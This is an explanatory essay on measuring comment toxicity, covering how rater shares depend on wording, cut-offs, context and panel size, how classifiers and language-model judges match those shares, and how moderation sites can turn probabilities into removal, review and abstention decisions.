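The label in the question affects what people look for in a post. Before the large survey, its researchers asked separate groups how they decide whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". About 60% of the "toxic" group mentioned insults, compared with 43% of the "offensive" group. About 10% of the "toxic" group mentioned unconstructive or off-topic posts, but nobody in the "hateful" group did.

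When raters use a scale with several levels, the share who agree also depends on the cut-off. One tweet in the survey called someone "a weirdo making memes online all day". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. The share who found it toxic is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on whether the count starts at "very", "moderately" or "slightly". The survey's researchers started at "moderately", so they would have recorded 0.6.

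Context also affects how toxic a comment seems. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, notes that the Civil Comments raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. Their share therefore predicts how someone would react to the comment in isolation, which is not how most of a site's readers see it. When Suvarna and colleagues added an invented conversation around their posts, some verdicts changed in each direction. The added context tended to make posts about Muslims, women and Black people look more toxic and posts about the other groups look less toxic.

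### Forced choices and response sets

Most rating tasks make raters pick one answer, even if they think more than one is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this a forced choice. Raters can instead mark every answer they find reasonable, which gives a response set. A yes/no question about toxicity has three possible sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both.

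Suppose three panels of raters must label the sarcastic reply "Well done, genius" as either "toxic" or "not toxic". On the first panel, everyone accepts both labels and picks one at random. On the second, half accept only "toxic" and half accept only "not toxic". On the third, everyone accepts both labels but picks "not toxic" to give the writer the benefit of the doubt.

| Panel | Share who pick "toxic" when forced | Share who accept "toxic" |
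|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts both, picks at random | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two opposed halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone accepts both, picks "not toxic" | 0 | 1 |

The first two panels differ only in their response sets. The first and third panels hold the same opinion, but their forced shares are 0.5 and 0.

Guerdan and colleagues explain how a forced share comes about in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They write it as

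*O* = *F*(*E*θ*)

where θ* lists what fraction of the population would give each response set after careful thought. The matrix *E* contains the chances that a rater mistakenly gives a different set, and *F* contains the chances that a rater with a given set picks each single answer. The result, *O*, is the forced share for each answer.

For example, suppose 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. One rater in ten mistakenly gives one of the other two sets of labels, each equally likely. Those who accept both pick "toxic" a quarter of the time.

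| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After careful thought (θ*) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| With mistakes (*E*θ*) | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.39 |
| Forced to choose (*O*) | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |

About 70% of these raters accept "toxic", but only 40% pick it when forced to choose one label. The mistakes mostly cancel out, so nearly all of the gap comes from the forced choice.

Nobody can tell from the 0.40 alone which labels each rater would accept. It could also come from a population in which 40% accept only "toxic" and 60% accept only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices determine the response sets only when each possible set has its own answer option. A developer could meet this condition by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. Civil Comments offered "Hard to Say", but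 its published data combine that answer with "Not Toxic".

The decomposition assumes that all raters of an item have the same error rates and resolve their doubts in the same way. This may be wrong when raters' backgrounds matter. If members of a targeted group choose "toxic" when in doubt and others choose "not toxic", the forced shares of the two groups will differ even if their response sets are identical.

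Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on language models used as judges, which rate the outputs of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with human ratings. The latest version of the paper covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, one of which uses Civil Comments. In the worst case, the judge that scored best against forced choices performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets. According to Guerdan's code repository, models differ in how they pick an answer when forced to choose among several that seem reasonable. A judge can therefore match people's forced answers and still disagree with them about which answers are reasonable.

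Performance here means, for instance, how often a judge and a human panel would make the same decision to allow or remove an item. The panel's decision depends on the fraction of its members who accept a label, so the test favours judges chosen with response sets. The 31% shows that forced choices are a poor substitute for response sets, but not that every developer needs response sets.

Civil Comments contains no response sets, so the researchers had to assume a probability, β, that someone who answered "Not Toxic" or "Hard to Say" would also have accepted "Toxic". If 40% of raters called a comment toxic, the share who would accept that label is 0.4 + 0.6β, which is more than half when β is above 1/6. Whether a site that removes anything most raters could reasonably call toxic would remove this comment therefore depends on β, which the data can't provide. According to an estimate in the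 repository, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well.

The two formats estimate the probabilities of different events. A forced share estimates the probability that the next rater would pick "toxic" if they had to choose, and a response-set share estimates the probability that they would consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. For response sets, the probabilities of "toxic" and "not toxic" can add up to more than 1. A model trained on forced votes should match the forced share if its users want to predict forced votes, but a score of 0.5 doesn't show them whether readers disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

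### Four raters or a hundred

Even with the right people and the right question, a small panel measures the share badly. If a fraction θ of the population would say "toxic" and *n* random members vote, the standard error of the share is

√(θ(1 − θ)/*n*)

When a comment divides the population evenly (θ = 0.5), the standard error of the observed share is 0.25 with four raters and 0.05 with a hundred. Four raters will split two to two only 37.5% of the time and will all give the same answer 12.5% of the time.

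According to Yue, 66% of the comments in Civil Comments have exactly four raters. Under the usual cut-off of 0.5, a tie counts as toxic. The table gives the chance that a comment gets a toxic label under this rule.

| True share | 4 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 15% | below 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 54% |

With four raters, a comment that only 40% of the population finds toxic is more likely than not to be labeled toxic.

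The large survey used five raters per comment, a number chosen after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78% of the comments, the average of five ratings was within 10% of the average of all ten. This test overstates the accuracy of five raters, because the ten-person average includes the same five people and has its own sampling error, 0.16 when opinion is evenly split.

Small panels also make people look more united than they are. On average, the variance in the votes of a panel of *n* raters is only 1 − 1/*n* of the variance in the population, or three-quarters with four raters. The problem is worse when there are many labels. Inoshita studied Reddit comments with emotion labels from an average of 3.4 raters each, and estimated how much of a classifier's error came from disagreement that no text-only model could avoid. The estimate ranged from 38% to an impossible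 103%, depending on the correction for small panels. The only firm conclusion was that the share is at least about a third.

The number of raters can change findings about how people behave. Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when using all the raters' votes, but 1.63 times as likely when using one random rater per comment. The figure probably fell because single votes are noisier, and noise weakens the measured connection.

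Some Civil Comments items have many more than four raters. This could be because disputed comments went to extra raters, or because some comments were reused to check raters' accuracy. Extra raters make the share for a disputed comment more precise, but they can also distort the data in two ways.

First, disputed comments contribute more votes. Suppose everyone finds 80 of 100 comments harmless and the population splits evenly on the other 20. Each comment gets four raters, and if those four disagree, six more vote. The table gives the expected results.

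| | Four raters for every comment | Six more if the first four disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in total | 400 | 505 |
| "Toxic" votes | 40 | 92.5 |
| "Toxic" votes as a fraction of all votes | 10% | 18% |
| Average of the comments' shares | 10% | 10% |

The chance that a random rater calls a random comment toxic is 10% under both policies. But a model that couldn't tell the 100 comments apart would learn to output 0.18 if the developer trained it on every vote under the second policy. Training on each comment's share, or giving each comment the same total weight, fixes this.

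The second distortion affects the shares themselves, because voting stops if the first four raters all agree, before anyone can dissent. Under the same policy, a comment that 70% of the population would call toxic gets an average recorded share of 0.74, and one that 90% would call toxic gets 0.94. If the data show the order of the votes, a developer can avoid the bias by using only the first four on every comment, but this loses the precision that the later votes add. Lourie and colleagues' curve over possible shares can use all the votes, because the rule for stopping does not change what a given set of votes implies about θ.

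## How well models match the share and what decisions can take from it

A developer can measure a comment's share more precisely by hiring more raters, but a classifier has to predict the share for comments that nobody has rated. Models trained on raters' votes often predict it better than general-purpose language models do. Even a perfectly predicted share may not be the number a site needs to decide what to do with a comment.

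### Yadav's audit

Yadav tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. The test set was 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. Most came from a sample of 119,442 chosen to include many comments with shares between 0.2 and 0.8, because ordinary traffic contains few of them. A second, random sample had 24,965 comments, and 1,749 comments were in both samples.

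The model answered ten yes/no questions about each comment. The main question was whether the comment was toxic by the dataset's own definition. Six were about kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

The main answer had an ECE of 0.25 against the rater shares on the whole set and 0.33 on the random sample. Its scores were much too high. When the model gave 0.97, an average of only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. It gave 0.96 to a comment thanking somebody for "clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters had called toxic. That score is far too high as the probability that the next rater would call the comment toxic, but it could be about right as the probability that the comment meets a definition of toxicity that covers insults.

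Yadav then fitted a curve that converts each score into an average share without changing the order of the scores. This reduced the ECE on the random sample from 0.33 to 0.13. Such a curve should remove nearly all the error on data similar to the data it was fitted to. Yadav may have fitted it to the whole set, where contested comments are much more common than in ordinary traffic, which would explain the remaining error.

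A model that matched the shares would also give disputed comments scores near 0.5. Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most evenly split votes as disputed. When a disputed comment was paired with one of the others, the model scored the disputed one closer to 0.5 only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

The six questions about kinds of toxicity worked better. Yadav calculated the entropy of each answer, which is highest when the answer is 0.5, and averaged the six. This average was higher for the disputed comment 75% of the time. For example, a comment might score 0.95 for toxicity but 0.5 for insult and 0.4 for identity attack, so the other answers would show uncertainty that the main score doesn't.

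This method depends on asking the right questions. With the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets, it identified the disputed comment only 52% of the time. With the six questions that had worked on Civil Comments, its accuracy also fell to 52% on a separate set of hate-speech posts.

### Specialist and frontier models

Yadav compared several models on 435 comments, half of which a majority of raters had labeled toxic. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair of comments correctly.

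| Model | Scores the comment with a toxic majority higher | Scores the disputed comment closer to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 97% | 77% |
| Perspective | 95% | 75% |
| HateBERT, trained on Civil Comments | 95% | 70% |
| Detoxify, version trained on Wikipedia comments | 88% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 81% | 58% |
| The cheap commercial model | 79% | 56% |

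The specialist models did best at both tasks, and their ordinary scores identified disputed comments better than the six extra questions did. But the top three had trained on Civil Comments, probably including these 435 comments, so some of their advantage may come from memorization. Five "guard" models, which developers use to block unsafe requests and answers, ranked the toxic comment higher only 57% to 83% of the time. Yadav points out that developers tune guard models to catch clear policy violations, not to rank borderline comments.

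Yadav also asked 14 frontier language models for the probability that a comment was toxic, using 56 comments chosen to cover the whole range of shares. The models ranked pairs of comments correctly 84% to 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the cheap model. Only the best, GPT-5.6-sol, was significantly better than the cheap model. Their ECEs ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

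Those ECEs are a poor measure of how well the models match the shares, because Yadav appears to have calculated them against majority labels. If the 56 shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that output every share exactly would have an ECE of 0.25, worse than all 14, but a Brier score of about 0.08, better than the best model's 0.13. The ECEs are also unreliable because there are so few comments. If Yadav used ten bins, each would hold about six comments, and the observed frequency in a bin could have a standard error of 0.2.

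Yue tested newer Claude models on far more data. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% of 1.25 million Civil Comments toxic, while a majority of raters labeled only 7.6% toxic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Yue gave both models the same four-level question that the raters had answered.

One cause was the word "you". Among comments that most raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Raising the cut-off doesn't fix this. When Yue let each of seven language models flag only as many comments as the raters had, all seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" at least three times as often as those with none. A curve like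 Yadav's would have the same problem, because it treats all comments with the same score alike.

### Asking models how people will disagree

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using language models to predict how raters would split when labeling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. One was to ask the model what fraction of raters would give a label. The other was to ask ten times for the most likely human label and count the answers. Asking for the fraction matched the raters' actual split more closely in more than 90% of comparisons. This makes sense because a model that predicts a 60 to 40 split should give the same most likely label all ten times.

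Some of the models had learned to reason by solving problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics. On items that divided raters, these models were more accurate than similar models without that training in only 18% of comparisons. The other models usually improved when they wrote out their reasoning first, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable answers focused on the written guideline and assumed that all raters would apply it the same way, while the other considered people's different backgrounds. The first approach suits the standard-met probability, but the researchers had asked about the share.

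None of the models did well on the divided items. The minority on these items was always between a third and a half of the raters, so answering 0.5 every time would never be off by more than 0.17. The best language model's average error was 0.16 to 0.18, depending on the dataset, though the models had no indication that every item was contested. Two much smaller models that Ni and colleagues had trained on rater shares did better on four of the five datasets. The language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

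*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models on 2,000 Reddit comments. Each model labeled every comment 40 times, choosing from 28 emotion labels, and the researchers compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the raters' labels. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on the same dataset.

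They also measured the distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.45 to 0.59 for the language models and 0.30 for the trained model. Correcting the language models' answers afterwards reduced the distance by at most 14%. Even when all the raters had chosen the same emotion, the distance was 0.31 to 0.56, so part of the mismatch does not come from disagreement between people. The trained model's distance may be too low, because the model could have seen some of the test comments during training. The comparison also relies on counting repeated answers, which was the weaker method in the tests by Ni and colleagues.

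*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in four small open models on four sets of moderation data. All four models became less certain as raters disagreed more. But when the models chose a label that no rater had given, the larger ones were more confident in it than the smaller ones.

### Predicting particular raters

In the latest Learning with Disagreements competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, teams could predict the rater shares, the answers of individual raters, or both. The competition had fifteen teams and four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The three best teams at predicting shares all predicted each rater's answer first and then combined the answers. The runner-up gave a language model ten earlier answers from each rater (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).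 The winning team also found that earlier answers helped a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference.

On the irony data, the best predictions missed the share by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.26 for a baseline that always predicted the most common pattern of votes. Models may not be able to do much better, because most items had only about five raters. When the true share is 0.7, the share among five raters is off by 0.17 on average.

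However, every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A team that knew who had voted could therefore match the recorded share by predicting those particular people's votes, including any unusual ones. Doing so wouldn't show that a model can predict the next rater from the wider population. Even known raters were hard to predict. The winning system got 29% of individual answers about irony wrong, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common answer.

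### When to remove a comment

A site with a good estimate of the probability *p* that a comment is harmful can decide what to do by comparing costs. Let *C*_fn be the cost of leaving a harmful comment up (a false negative) and *C*_fp the cost of removing a harmless one (a false positive). The expected costs are

leave it up: *p* × *C*_fn

remove it: (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp

Removal is cheaper when *p* × *C*_fn is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp, which rearranges to

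*p* > *C*_fp / (*C*_fn + *C*_fp)

If leaving a harmful comment up has a loss of 4 and removing a harmless one has a loss of 1, the threshold for removal is 0.2. At *p* = 0.3, the expected loss is 1.2 for leaving the comment up and 0.7 for removing it, so the site should remove it even though it is probably harmless.

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, count a language model's output as toxic if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or more. As a decision rule, that cut-off would be right only if the score were the probability of toxicity and flagging a harmless output were as bad as missing a toxic one.

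Here *p* is the probability that the standard is met, and using the share instead can change the decision. When seven of ten raters think "tourists" is a code word, the probability that they are right can be as low as 0.17 if few comments use the code and the raters tend to make the same mistakes. A moderator who removes comments above a threshold of 0.2 would remove this one based on the share but leave it up based on the probability.

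The share can be the right number if the site counts losses reader by reader instead. Suppose leaving a comment up is a loss of 4 for each reader who objects to it, and removing it is a loss of 1 for every other reader. When a fraction *s* of readers object, the average loss per reader is 4*s* for leaving it up and 1 − *s* for removing it, so the threshold is again 0.2. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the comment is actually harmful. But it lets a fifth of the readers have a comment removed, which is a policy about whose objections count rather than a precaution against error. Yadav uses the share this way and describes the results as expected policy costs for the population of raters.

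### Two comments at 0.3

Counting harm reader by reader also requires knowing how much each objection matters. In the table, 30% of readers object to each of two comments, but one comment is mildly rude and the other frightens the people who object to it.

| | Mildly rude | Threatening to a few |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who object | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost to each of them if it stays up | 1 | 20 |
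| Cost to each other reader if it disappears | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of leaving it up | 0.3 | 6 |
| Average cost of removing it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cheaper action | leave it up | remove it |

The threshold is 0.5 for the rude comment and 1/21, or about 0.05, for the threatening one. A model that predicts the share perfectly gives both comments a score of 0.3, so no single cut-off can treat both correctly.

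Separate scores for different kinds of harm would help, because a site could set a lower threshold for threats and severe toxicity than for rudeness. Civil Comments includes shares for both threats and severe toxicity. But the share of raters who call a comment a threat doesn't measure how frightened they are. To learn that, a developer would have to ask raters how serious the harm is, or ask the people the comment threatens.

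### When an expert's opinion helps

Suppose both kinds of error cost 1, *p* is 0.5, and an expert check costs 0.1. Acting without the check has an expected cost of 0.5. If the question is whether "tourists" is a code word, and the expert can find out from the commenter's other posts, the expected cost falls to 0.1, the price of the check. A perfect expert's check is worth buying whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. At *p* = 0.5, an expert who is right 80% of the time lowers the expected cost to 0.3, including the check, and one who is right less than 60% of the time isn't worth consulting.

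*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on when a model should consult an expert, uses a cost of the same form, the consultation fee plus the squared difference between the expert's answer and the outcome. The formula works only if there is an outcome for the expert to be right about.

Now suppose that 50 of 100 readers find "Well done, genius" insulting, and that everyone knows it was sarcastic. If an expert also finds it insulting, the share becomes 51 out of 101. About half of the readers will be unhappy whatever the site does, so the loss is still about 0.5, plus 0.1 for the expert.

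The expert can do more if the site has authorized them to decide what its rule covers. Once they decide that sarcastic praise counts as an insult, the comment breaks the rule, and a moderator who removes it applies the rule correctly. If the site counts only misapplied rules as errors, the expected cost is 0.1. The decision can also settle thousands of similar comments for one fee. But it doesn't reduce the number of readers who disagree, so a site that counts their unhappiness in that total saves nothing on this comment.

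What raters noticed can give a developer some idea of which situation applies. In the HateXplain dataset, raters marked the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that the marked words overlapped substantially in 73% of the pairs of raters who had chosen different labels. If people choose different labels because of the same words, showing those words to another person probably won't settle the matter. The same study found that neither soft labels nor a model with a separate output for each rater made the choice between the two labels more accurate on disputed posts, though the model with separate outputs was suitably uncertain about them.

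### Which comments to send to review

Sites can't afford to have people review every comment, so many send reviewers the ones a model is least certain about. Yadav argues that finding the comments people disagree about takes a different signal from finding the comments where a mistake would be serious. Yadav's main example assigns a penalty of 5 to leaving a toxic comment up, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a review. The share of raters who call a comment toxic again serves as the probability that it is toxic.

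| Share | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Review reduces expected loss most at the removal threshold of 1/6, where both automatic actions have the same expected loss. At 0.5, where people disagree most, review doesn't reduce it at all, because the site can remove the comment with an expected loss of only 0.5.

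Yadav tested several ways of choosing comments for review and averaged the loss over all possible amounts of review. Choosing at random gave an average loss of 0.546. Choosing the comments with the most doubt across the six questions, which was the best way to find disputed comments, gave 0.542. Choosing those with a main score closest to 0.5 gave 0.504, and perfect knowledge of the shares would have given 0.417.

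The main score did well by accident, because the model's scores were so inflated that 0.5 corresponded to a share of about 0.24, which is close to 1/6. After Yadav corrected the scores, choosing the comments closest to 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing at random. It is safer to use the corrected probabilities to calculate the expected loss of the better automatic action, and to review the comments where that loss is highest. This gave 0.505.

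The result also depends on the penalties chosen. Across 15 combinations of penalties, doubt across the six questions did better than the main score only when the penalty for leaving a toxic comment up was just twice the penalty for removing a harmless one, which puts the threshold at 1/3, nearer to an even split. All of these calculations assume that a reviewer settles each case and that each review adds a fixed penalty. Yadav describes the reviewer's decision as an authoritative policy decision and not necessarily the discovery of a fact.

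Someone who wants to send value conflicts to people with that authority needs to know why raters disagree, as well as how much. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look for clues in the reasons language models give. They give five copies of one model different instructions, such as to prevent harm or to protect free expression. Each copy decides whether to keep a post and explains why. If the explanations are similar but the decisions differ, the system treats the case as a possible value conflict.

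In a test on 1,000 hate-speech items, the system was given one item from the quarter with the most human disagreement and one other, and it ranked the disputed item higher 72% of the time. The figure was 61% using a single copy's stated confidence and 66% using the split in the five copies' votes. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.81 on items where the copies gave similar reasons for different decisions, and 0.73 where both reasons and decisions differed.

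That shows the system can predict whether people disagree, but Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that it can't distinguish a conflict of values from missing context or careless rating. A developer could test this by showing raters the missing context and asking them again. If the system works as intended, their answers should converge less often on the posts it marks as value conflicts than on the others.

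### Abstaining

A model can also decline to answer. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, have a model abstain when its probabilities are far from what people would probably say:

1. A base model, trained on majority labels, gives a probability for each label.
2. A second model estimates how raters would vote. For hate speech, it combines predictions for 24 individual raters. For inference between sentences, it learns from ChaosNLI's shares of 100 raters.
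3. If the two sets of probabilities are too far apart, the system abstains. Otherwise it gives the base model's answer.

If the base model gives 0.95 and the estimated share is 0.6, the gap of 0.35 may be large enough for the system to abstain. If both are 0.5, there is no gap, and the system would answer even though the estimate is an even split among raters. Khurana and colleagues therefore usually add the base model's entropy to the gap, so that the system also abstains when the base model's prediction is uncertain.

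For hate speech, the method did about as well as the simpler rule of abstaining when the base model's confidence is low, and it did better on three datasets that the models had not seen. The gain was larger for inference, where the method could answer 36% of the items with the threshold set for 90% accuracy and the simpler rule could answer 8%, although the test had only 312 items. The method needs either about 100 ratings on each of a small set of items or thousands of labels from each of several raters.

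The system abstains both when the base model's prediction of what people think is wrong and when people probably disagree, so a moderator can't tell from an abstention alone what to do next. A better model would fix the first problem, while the second may need a decision about the site's rules. If the estimate of the raters' votes is good enough to trigger an abstention, the developer could show it to the moderator.

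### One score or several

Baan and colleagues point in this direction when they advise giving users both the predicted human answers and the chance that the model is mistaken. But two outputs help only if they describe different events. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score. The label is the majority's, and the confidence should match the share of raters who chose it. The label and confidence together therefore give the predicted share of raters who chose "offensive", which is 0.7 for "offensive, confidence 0.7" and 0.3 for "not offensive, confidence 0.7". The researchers also instruct the model to base its confidence on how clear and complete the evidence is, but in training they reward it for matching the raters' agreement.

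A more useful set of scores for "Well done, genius" might be:

- about 50 in 100 readers would call it insulting
- there is a 95% chance that it breaks the site's rule, which covers sarcastic praise
- the harm to those who object is slight

A moderator could use the first number to predict complaints, the second to enforce the rule and the third to decide how urgent the case is. If all three were combined into a single toxicity score of 0.5, the moderator might send a clear violation to an expert or leave it up.

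Extra scores also have drawbacks. People misread even a single probability of rain, and three percentages give them more to confuse. Each score also needs its own test data: several ratings per comment for the share, a sample that trained reviewers have checked against the rule for the second score, and ratings of seriousness for the third. Without such data, the extra numbers could be guesses that look precise.

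A single score is enough for a system that makes one kind of decision automatically, as long as the score describes the event that matters for that decision. A filter that enforces a rule can use the probability of a violation, and a forecast of complaints can use the share. Separate scores are worth the extra work when people use the same model for different purposes, as they did with Perspective, or when a person reviews the difficult cases. A developer with only votes on toxicity can report the first of the three scores but would need new data for the other two.
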